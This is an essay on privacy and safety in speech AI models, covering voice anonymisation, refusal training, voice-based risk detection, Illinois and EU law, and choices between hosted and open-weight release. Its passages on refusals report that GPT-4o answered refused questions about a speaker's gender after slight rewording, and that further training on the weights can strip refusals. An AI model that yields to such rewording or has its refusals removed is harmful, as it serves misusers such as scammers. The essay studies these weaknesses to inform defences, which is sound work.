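In *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge*, Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues (2026) compared dozens of such systems. They assumed an attacker who has other recordings of the speaker and a copy of the anonymisation software. The attacker trains a program to decide whether two recordings come from the same person, and the organisers set it to miss true matches at the same rate as it reports false ones. That rate was 4.6% for unprotected speech, and a rate of 50% would mean the attacker was guessing.

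The most private system was a simple cascade that transcribed the speech and read the text aloud in a new voice. It raised the attacker's error rate to 49.5%, and speech recognition still got over 96% of the words right. But software that sorted the resulting speech into four emotions scored only 30.6%, when guessing would score 25%. Another system kept much more of the emotion (60.8%) and still raised the error rate to 40.4%, although it didn't comply with all the challenge rules. One team switched at random between a private method and a more expressive one, so a developer could choose the balance by changing how often the system used each.

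These results come from audiobook readings and recordings of ten actors, all in English. They don't show whether anonymisation would suit the pronunciation tutor. The organisers measured whether software could still recognise the words, and a system that changed "ship" to "sheep" might still score well on that measure.

A tutor or assistant would also have to anonymise speech during the conversation. *LiveAnon* (2026) does this as the audio arrives, and describes trade-offs between speed and quality and between privacy and preserving emotion.

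He and colleagues also suggest anonymising the voices in the training data so that the model never learns which voice belongs to which name. Another possibility is to limit what the model can do with a voice it has received. In *No More, No Less*, Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026) propose switching off part of a language model's internal computation for requests that don't need it. The proposal is for language models in general, and they would still have to show that the method can separate a speaker's identity from the words.

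Even a perfect transcript can reveal who is speaking through their choice of words. In He and colleagues' own experiment, GPT-4o attributed 119 of Trump's 150 clips to him from the transcript. *Content Anonymization for Privacy in Long-form Audio* (2025) cites research that recovered speakers' identities from automatic transcripts, including ones with errors, and proposes having a language model paraphrase the text. Paraphrasing is hardly worth the trouble for a kitchen timer, and it would be a poor solution for the anonymous reporting line if it changed a detail of the complaint.

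### Is refusal training enough?

It is simpler to give the model the whole voice and train it to refuse improper questions, but He and colleagues argue that such training is too easy to get round. For example, GPT-4o refused every plain question about a speaker's gender, but after slight changes to the instructions it answered and was right more than 90% of the time.

Refusals are still worth having because they will probably stop a curious user who asks only once. *SEA-SpeechBench* (2026), a set of tests in Southeast Asian languages, found that GPT-4o refused 89.5% of questions on speaker recognition and answered the rest correctly. An operator can get around refusals more easily, because operators write the model's instructions and can try different versions on thousands of recordings.

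Refusal training also doesn't stop a voice from influencing a model's other answers, as Holtermann and colleagues' study of gender stereotyping showed. In one of He and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o recommended promotion for 13 of 20 male voices and 8 of 23 female voices speaking the same sentence. With so few voices, chance could explain the difference. If the model received only a transcript, the sound of the voice couldn't influence its answer.

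The two approaches work well together. Least privilege suits tasks that need only words, and refusals have to cover the tasks that need more.

### Do images pose the same risk?

Critics might also object that the proposal singles out speech, even though models can also recognise faces and work out where a photograph was taken. He and colleagues reply that speech is easier to filter. Software can separate the words from the voice, whereas the useful and the sensitive parts of an image are often the same. They add that people can switch off a camera, but can't talk to an assistant without using their voice.

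The objection supports extending the principle to images more than it supports dropping it. He et al. mention a report that faces were blurred before pictures reached GPT-4V, an earlier OpenAI model, which is the visual equivalent of anonymising a voice.

### When safety depends on the voice

A more serious problem is that a safety check may need the same cues an operator could abuse. *Towards Probing Speech-Specific Risks in Large Multimodal Models* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) sets out eight categories of risk that depend on how somebody speaks, including threats, malicious sarcasm, and mocking imitation of a person's age, gender or ethnicity. All of these can look harmless in a transcript. But access to the sound hardly helped at the time, because Gemini 1.5 Pro detected the risks only slightly better than chance.

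Newer models often detect such cues but fail to act on them, as Wang and colleagues found with children's voices. The researchers also tested slurred speech, such as someone slurring while asking how to start a car and drive away immediately, and angry voices asking about using a dangerous tool. Gemini 3 Pro took the slurring into account in 76% of cases and the anger in only 16%. For GPT-4o's audio model, the figures were 3% and 0%. The researchers had reminded every model that the voice might matter, so models might do worse without the reminder.

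When the cue was described in writing instead, the safest of three text models responded properly to 100% of the slurred requests and 89% of the angry ones. This suggests a compromise that fits least privilege fairly well. A small, separate detector would check the audio for a few specific signs, such as distress or a child's voice, and add a written note to the transcript, so the language model would get the warning without the rest of the voice.

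The written notes in the experiment were always correct, but a real detector would make mistakes. It would also miss any cue its designers hadn't thought of, and it is much harder to establish that a speaker sounds sarcastic than that the speaker is a child. Like voice-based age checks, the detector would reduce speakers' privacy. A crisis helpline might still do better to give the model the full audio, because a tremor in the caller's voice may matter more than the words.

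### Voiceprints in Illinois

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act gives companies a financial reason to collect less. A company must give written notice and get written consent before it collects a voiceprint, a set of voice measurements that can identify the speaker. People can sue for $1,000 over a negligent violation and $5,000 over an intentional or reckless one. An ordinary recording is not a voiceprint, and courts haven't settled when it becomes one.

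In *Delgado v. Meta*, a Facebook user claimed that Meta had collected her voiceprint through its audio features. Meta replied that it had never used her recordings to identify her. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *The Voiceprint You Didn't Mean to Create*, the judge refused to end the case on that ground, writing that the law "applies if it could". The ruling lets the claim proceed but doesn't decide it.

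If other courts agree, a model that can recognise people by voice might fall under the law even if its maker never uses the ability. He and colleagues consider this an open question, because nobody has established whether the numbers inside a speech model count as voiceprints. A cascaded system would help a company's case, but only if the company is careful with the recordings. Part of the evidence in *Delgado* was that Meta could link voice recordings to user accounts, which a company can do whatever its language model receives.

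The possible damages have shrunk. Illinois courts used to count every scan as a separate violation, so a company that negligently took a user's voiceprint 200 times could owe that user $200,000. A 2024 amendment limits damages to one payment per person, which would be $1,000 in this example. On 1 April 2026, a federal appeals court applied the limit to pending cases, as the law firm Reed Smith's *The Clay Decision* explains. A class action by 100,000 users could still cost a company $100 million.

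National Law Review's *Illinois BIPA Suit Targets AI Note‑Takers* (2026) describes a new suit that accuses the meeting assistant Fireflies of keeping voiceprints of everyone in a meeting, including people who never signed up for the service. In May 2026, journalists, audiobook narrators and other voice professionals sued nine companies, including Google, Apple, Amazon and Microsoft, according to *BIPA AI Class Action*, a page by Loevy + Loevy, a law firm that brings such claims. Biometric Update's *Tech giants sued under BIPA over voiceprints used to train AI* reports that the suit against Google covers the models behind Gemini Live.

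The May lawsuits concern the people whose recordings trained the models, so giving a finished model only transcripts wouldn't address them. Anonymising the training voices might, but He and colleagues doubt that developers can reliably remove such information from a model that has already learned it.

### Emotion recognition in the European Union

The EU's AI Act bans using AI to infer people's emotions in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban took effect on 2 February 2025, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. It applies even if the inference is accurate and doesn't lead to discrimination.

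Amendments published in July 2026 postponed other parts of the Act, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports. The detailed duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, a class that includes many permitted uses of emotion recognition, now begin on 2 December 2027, according to the law firm VdA. The duty to notify people when a system recognises their emotions still took effect in August 2026, according to FinTech Global's *Brussels delays high-risk AI rules, not the rulebook itself*.

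A provider of a general-purpose speech model can't easily enforce the ban, because it often doesn't know whether a recording comes from an office or a living room. He and colleagues note that the European Commission expects providers to forbid banned uses in their contracts and to act when they learn of a banned use. The company using the model knows the setting, so it can better decide what the model should hear.

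A call centre could apply this proposal by giving the model the customer's audio but only a transcript of the employee's words. The centre may not use a speech model to judge its employees' emotions, unless a medical or safety exception applies. The ban doesn't protect customers in the same way, but the centre has to tell them if it analyses their emotions. Anonymising the employee's voice wouldn't solve the problem if the software preserved the emotion.

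## Who may have the model: withheld weights, waiting lists and open release

Least privilege limits the audio a speech model receives. A developer can also decide who can use the model, and may keep it private, admit selected testers, host it, or publish its parameters for anyone to download. The choice matters because account closures and most of a provider's other controls don't work against a phone scammer who runs an open-weight model.

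### Impact statements from 2023 to 2026

Papers that introduce speech models often include a short statement about possible harms. These statements have become more specific since 2023 but still contain little evidence about misuse.

In *Textually Pretrained Speech Language Models*, Nguyen, Hassid and colleagues (2023) turned text models into speech models by training them further on 150,000 hours of recordings, and they published the code and models. They wrote that speech models carry the same risks as text models, such as fake news, spam and election manipulation, while reaching more uses and languages. They tested none of these harms, and their results suggest that the models would have been poor tools for causing them. When choosing the sensible ending of a short spoken story from two options, the largest model was right 55% of the time, compared with 80% for people and 50% for guessing.

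In the same year, Gong, Luo and colleagues released a model that answers questions about everyday sounds (*Listen, Think, and Understand*, 2023). They acknowledged that somebody could adapt it for security-related tasks but called the risk "comparatively mitigated", because they hadn't designed it to recognise speech. This is a fair point about eavesdropping on conversations but less convincing for other kinds of surveillance, since the model could identify gunshots, footsteps and a man speaking in one recording.

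Later statements describe risks more specific to speech. Liu and Liu (2025), in *Enhancing Speech Large Language Models through Reinforced Behavior Alignment*, warn that better speech models may spread voice-based misinformation, impersonation, automated persuasion and surveillance. They want any release to come with documentation of where the training data came from, what uses are forbidden and how well the model works for different groups of people, and, where appropriate, with watermarks. They released no model and report no test of misuse.

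Their experiments are still relevant to refusals because they rewarded a model for giving consistent answers when different speakers made the same request, partly so that its refusals wouldn't depend on the voice. The consistency of Qwen2-Audio's answers rose from 82.6 to 96.2 out of 100. This score covers answers in general, so the consistency of its refusals may have improved more or less.

Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MetaSICL*, warn that adapting a speech model with little data "could lower the barrier to misuse". They provide evidence that adaptation is easy, but not that anyone has misused it. Their method first teaches a model to learn from examples. They then trained Qwen2.5-Omni on 200 to 430 recordings per language, with worked examples drawn from a separate set. This more than halved the character error rate of its Swahili transcripts. The method could help both health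 services and scammers understand more of the people they speak to.

### Research models kept private

In 2024, a research team that had trained its own speech models to study their safety decided not to publish the models or the training data, because people might misuse them. The team acknowledged that this would make the work harder to repeat, and considered publishing its test data instead.

If a team never shares a model, nobody outside the team can misuse it, but the benefit depends on what else is available. Anyone could already download Qwen-Audio, which answered many harmful spoken questions in Yang and colleagues' experiment, so keeping one more research model private can't have deprived a misuser of much. Publishing only the test data would have been a sensible compromise, since other researchers could have used it to compare models they already had.

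A developer can also begin by giving a few outside users access to a model. In March 2024, OpenAI gave about 10 developers access to its voice generator, Voice Engine, after planning for as many as 100. OpenAI reduced the number after hearing from policymakers, industry experts, educators and artists, according to The Japan Times (2024).

### Early access to Dessa

Block, the company behind Square and Cash App, took a similar approach with its full-duplex speech model Dessa. EconoTimes' *Block Limits Dessa Early Access to AI Safety Researchers* (2026) reports that co-founder Jack Dorsey announced the model on 23 October 2026, with no date for a public release. The News International's *Block’s Dessa AI voice model learned to talk without text* (2026) describes the model as a research preview.

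Block trained Dessa from scratch, using only recordings of human conversation. Block's announcement, *Dessa*, invites safety researchers to get in touch and says the company will give a small group early access "to find the risks we haven't anticipated".

Such testing is especially useful for Dessa because, unlike the open-weight models that Foo and Lee studied, it has no text model from which to inherit refusals. It would have to learn refusals from speech, and people seldom ask for help with a weapon in recorded conversations. Block's announcement describes no refusal training, moderation classifier or safety test results.

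Dessa is probably a weak source of dangerous knowledge, because text models are trained on hundreds of times more words. Its strength is that it sounds human. In Block's recordings it laughs in mid-sentence, gasps, and supplies a film title that the other speaker has forgotten. A scammer might find these abilities useful but would also need to control the conversation. Block says nobody steers Dessa in the recordings and the model generates its own words, voice and personality. Unless it can be made to follow instructions reliably, it would be hard to use for a planned fraud.

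Block also presents the model as a step towards safety, because a voice assistant should notice when somebody is in serious pain. The recordings show emotional replies, but they don't measure how often Dessa responds properly to distress. Gemini 3 Pro's results with children's and angry voices are a reason for caution, since a model can detect a vocal cue and fail to act on it.

A small group of testers can easily miss a rare fault. If a fault appears in 1 of every 1,000 conversations, ten testers who hold 50 conversations each have about a 39% chance of seeing it, while 100 testers have a chance of over 99%. Skilled testers would do better because they look for faults deliberately. OpenAI recruited more than 100 testers for GPT-4o, and Block doesn't say how many it wants.

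Dessa can run on a MacBook Pro with an M4 Max chip, so Block could give researchers their own copies. They could then study the model in more depth, but anyone with a similar laptop could run a leaked copy, and Block couldn't take it back. If Block hosted the model instead, it could end a tester's access at any time. Block didn't say in its announcement which it will do.

### Published code and data for Listen-Write-Speak

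Researchers at the Chinese company ModelBest and three universities were more open. In *Liberating LLM Capabilities in Full-Duplex Speech Models* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), they published the code, the dataset and a demonstration of Listen-Write-Speak, a full-duplex model that writes on the screen while it listens and talks. If someone asks for a computer program, the model writes the code and briefly explains it aloud.

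This removes one practical limit on spoken misuse, because literate users no longer have to follow long instructions by ear.

The list of published material doesn't mention the trained parameters, so Listen-Write-Speak may not be strictly open-weight. But another group could probably build something similar. Zhang and colleagues started from an existing full-duplex model based on Qwen3-8B, an open-weight language model, and trained it for 4,000 more steps on 32 A100 processors. That is expensive for an individual but feasible for a company or a well-organised criminal group.

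Zhang and colleagues write that they want others to be able to reproduce the work but will avoid "operational details that would materially lower the barrier to misuse". They don't identify those details. Their ethics statement recommends safeguards to anyone who deploys the model, but these are not binding. A licence could forbid particular uses, but the licensor would still have to find violators and sue them.

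On VoiceBench, a set of tests for voice assistants that includes the blunt AdvBench requests, Listen-Write-Speak scored 99.2% for refusing harmful spoken requests. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 VoiceChat scored 99.6%, and the older Moshi scored 44.2%. A newer model can therefore be much safer than an older one that people can still download. Like other AdvBench results, these scores are weak evidence of how a model handles harmful requests in everyday language.

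### What each route leaves under the developer's control

The table compares a hosted model with copies given to selected testers and with parameters that anyone can download.

| Control | Hosted model | Copies for selected testers | Public weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring conversations | Possible | Only if testers share their records | None |
| Limiting the number of requests | Possible | None | None |
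| Suspending a user | Ends access | Ends updates, but the copy still works | None |
| Correcting a fault | Reaches every user | Reaches testers who update | Reaches users who choose to update |
| Terms of use | Backed by suspension | Backed by agreements with known people | Backed by legal action, if the developer can identify the user |
| Built-in refusals | Users can't retrain the model without permission | Testers may be able to remove them | Users may be able to remove them |

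Monitoring and suspension can matter even if the model's refusals are the same. Suppose a model refuses 95% of harmful requests, and its host suspends anyone after detecting 10 attempts. If the host detects every attempt, a misuser gets 0.5 harmful answers on average before losing the account. If it detects only one attempt in five, the misuser makes about 50 attempts and gets 2.5 answers. Someone who runs the same model at home could make 1,000 attempts overnight and get 50. (These numbers are invented, and a banned user may be able to open another account.)

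Limits and suspensions work best against misuse that depends on volume, such as automated phone fraud, because a scammer who wants to hold thousands of conversations needs continued access to the model. They help less against a person who wants one set of instructions and needs only one answer.

Anyone who has the model's weights can also weaken its refusals by training it further. Roh and colleagues showed that even training on harmless audio can weaken them by accident. In the example, removing the refusals altogether would raise harmful answers from 50 to 1,000.

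Hosting gives a company these controls but doesn't ensure it uses them well. OpenAI suspended Kumma's maker only after PIRG's report, and it kept Advanced Voice Mode available alongside GPT-Live despite the older model's weaker safety scores. But OpenAI can still switch off the older model at any time, whereas nobody can withdraw every copy of Qwen-Audio.

### How much an open release adds

The risk from publishing a speech model depends on what people can already download. Someone who wants written instructions for a crime can ask an open-weight text model, so adding speech makes little difference unless they can't type. Scammers can already build a cascaded system. A full-duplex model would mainly give them faster, more natural conversation, and an end-to-end model would give them direct access to the victim's vocal cues.

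However, developers can use this comparison to justify almost any release, because each new model is usually only a little better than the last. If each of ten successive releases made fraudulent calls 10% more effective, calls made with the tenth model would be 2.6 times as effective as calls made with the model before the series. A developer who looked only at the latest step would miss most of that increase.

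A developer can host a model for a year, see how people misuse it, and then publish it, but can't reverse the decision to publish. This is a good argument for beginning with hosted access when a model has new abilities, and a weaker one when similar models are already public.

### The case for openness

Zheng and colleagues' experiment shows why open weights can matter for languages that large companies neglect. They gave Qwen2.5-Omni three worked examples with each recording, which anyone can do with a hosted model that accepts audio. They also trained the model, which requires the weights or a provider that offers training.

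| Language | Character error rate, original model | With three examples | With training and three examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 52.9% | 47.7% | 25.6% |
| Nepali | 70.7% | 69.5% | 58.5% |
| Telugu | 81.0% | 78.9% | 74.5% |
| Tamil | 80.5% | 78.1% | 71.9% |
| Gujarati | 81.8% | 76.1% | 71.3% |

Training helped in every language, and in Swahili it helped far more than examples alone. But a Telugu transcript with an error rate of 74.5% is still useless for most purposes. Open weights let local researchers work on the problem, but those researchers also need more recordings or a better model to start from.

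Openness could matter even more for languages without a writing system. A cascaded system can't work in such a language without translating first. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that models trained directly on speech could serve these languages, but they used only English recordings. Dessa is further evidence that a model can learn to converse without text, and Block lists learning new languages as a question for further research.

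Privacy is another reason to run a model at home. Home Assistant's *The era of open voice assistants has arrived* (2024) promotes an open voice assistant as a way for people to take back their privacy. The assistant can set timers, manage a shopping list and control devices, but at launch it couldn't fully handle general questions. A household doesn't need the most capable speech model to set a kitchen timer, so the privacy argument supports publishing modest models more strongly than powerful ones. The case for publishing powerful models is stronger if people use voice assistants to discuss their health or their marriage.

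Independent safety research also depends on access. Foo and Lee couldn't have located the layers that refusals depend on without examining the models' internal states, and Lin and colleagues needed the same access to develop SARSteer. Early access like Block's can support such work if researchers receive the parameters. But Block chooses the researchers, and critics it turns away can't check the chosen researchers' findings.

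Finally, hosting concentrates control over who may build what. OpenAI's power to suspend a careless toymaker was useful, but a provider could also suspend a telephone service for people who can't read, or raise its prices until the service closes. With open weights, the service could continue without the provider. Some control would remain, because training a new model takes a lot of equipment. Block used a rack of 72 Nvidia processors for Dessa and describes this as a small amount. Adapting a published model can take much less equipment. Gong and colleagues needed four graphics cards for about three days.

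Some of these benefits are possible without unrestricted release. A developer could give the parameters to universities and language organisations under an agreement, and offer everyone else a hosted version. This would keep most of the research and language benefits, but it would do less for private use or for people the developer has no reason to trust.

### Moderating speech and writing together

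Zhang and colleagues recommend that anyone who deploys a model like theirs moderate the spoken and written output together, refuse hazardous requests, and keep and audit logs of the output. They also recommend telling users that the on-screen text is a working aid and may be wrong.

Listen-Write-Speak shows why checking only one output isn't enough. It divides a conversation into one-second steps. At each step of an answer, it produces the words it will speak, then continues writing while a synthesiser reads them aloud. The voice might say, "I've put the steps on your screen," which a classifier checking only the speech would approve, while the writing explains how to commit a crime.

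In a test with ordinary questions, GPT-5 judged the spoken and written answers factually consistent in 589 of 636 cases, or 92.6%. Because of the other 47, one output can't be treated as a substitute for the other, although a factual disagreement isn't necessarily dangerous.

With both its written and spoken outputs counted, Listen-Write-Speak failed to refuse 4 of the 520 AdvBench requests. When the researchers scored only the spoken output, it failed to refuse 30. Some of the extra failures may have been harmless, for instance if the voice changed the subject while the writing contained the refusal. But a developer who checked only the writing would not know which spoken answers were harmful.

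Checking both the speech and the writing takes time. If the classifier waits for the writing, the voice starts later, but if it checks the speech first, the user may hear an introduction to an answer that the system then blocks. Checking the speech first seems better for most requests, because an introduction does little harm and a delay would make every conversation worse.

A text classifier will also miss a threatening tone. Roblox's *Launching More Languages for Our Open-Source Voice Safety Model* (2025) describes a voice chat classifier that other companies can use. On English conversations, it caught 59.1% of violations, up from 30.9% for the previous version, and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless speech. Roblox tested it on people talking to each other, so its accuracy may differ on a chatbot's output.

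Logs help a provider investigate complaints and notice repeated abuse that isn't visible in any single conversation. They also create a collection of private conversations that an employee could read or a thief could steal. With Listen-Write-Speak, logging only the model's output may be no less intrusive than recording users, because the model writes notes about the user's words while it listens. A log that includes these notes could reveal much of what the user said.

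A provider could keep only the conversations that a classifier flags. If 1,000 of a million conversations were harmful and the classifier performed as well as Roblox's, the provider would keep 591 harmful conversations and 9,990 harmless ones, about 1% of the total. It would lose the other 409 harmful ones. Keeping every conversation for a short time and flagged ones for longer would save some of those, but only if somebody complained before the provider deleted them.

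Zhang and colleagues accept that live voice needs rules on consent, storage and access. Consent is harder to obtain in speech than in typed chat because a microphone also picks up other people in the room, who may not have agreed to be recorded. A transcript would still contain their words even if the audio were deleted.

The proposed notice covers only the accuracy of the writing. It doesn't replace telling people that they are talking to an AI, which OpenAI already requires of developers. A dishonest operator can leave out both notices, and can skip moderation and logging when running the model on their own computer. The recommendations can make an honest company's product safer, but after an open release the developer cannot make anyone follow them.
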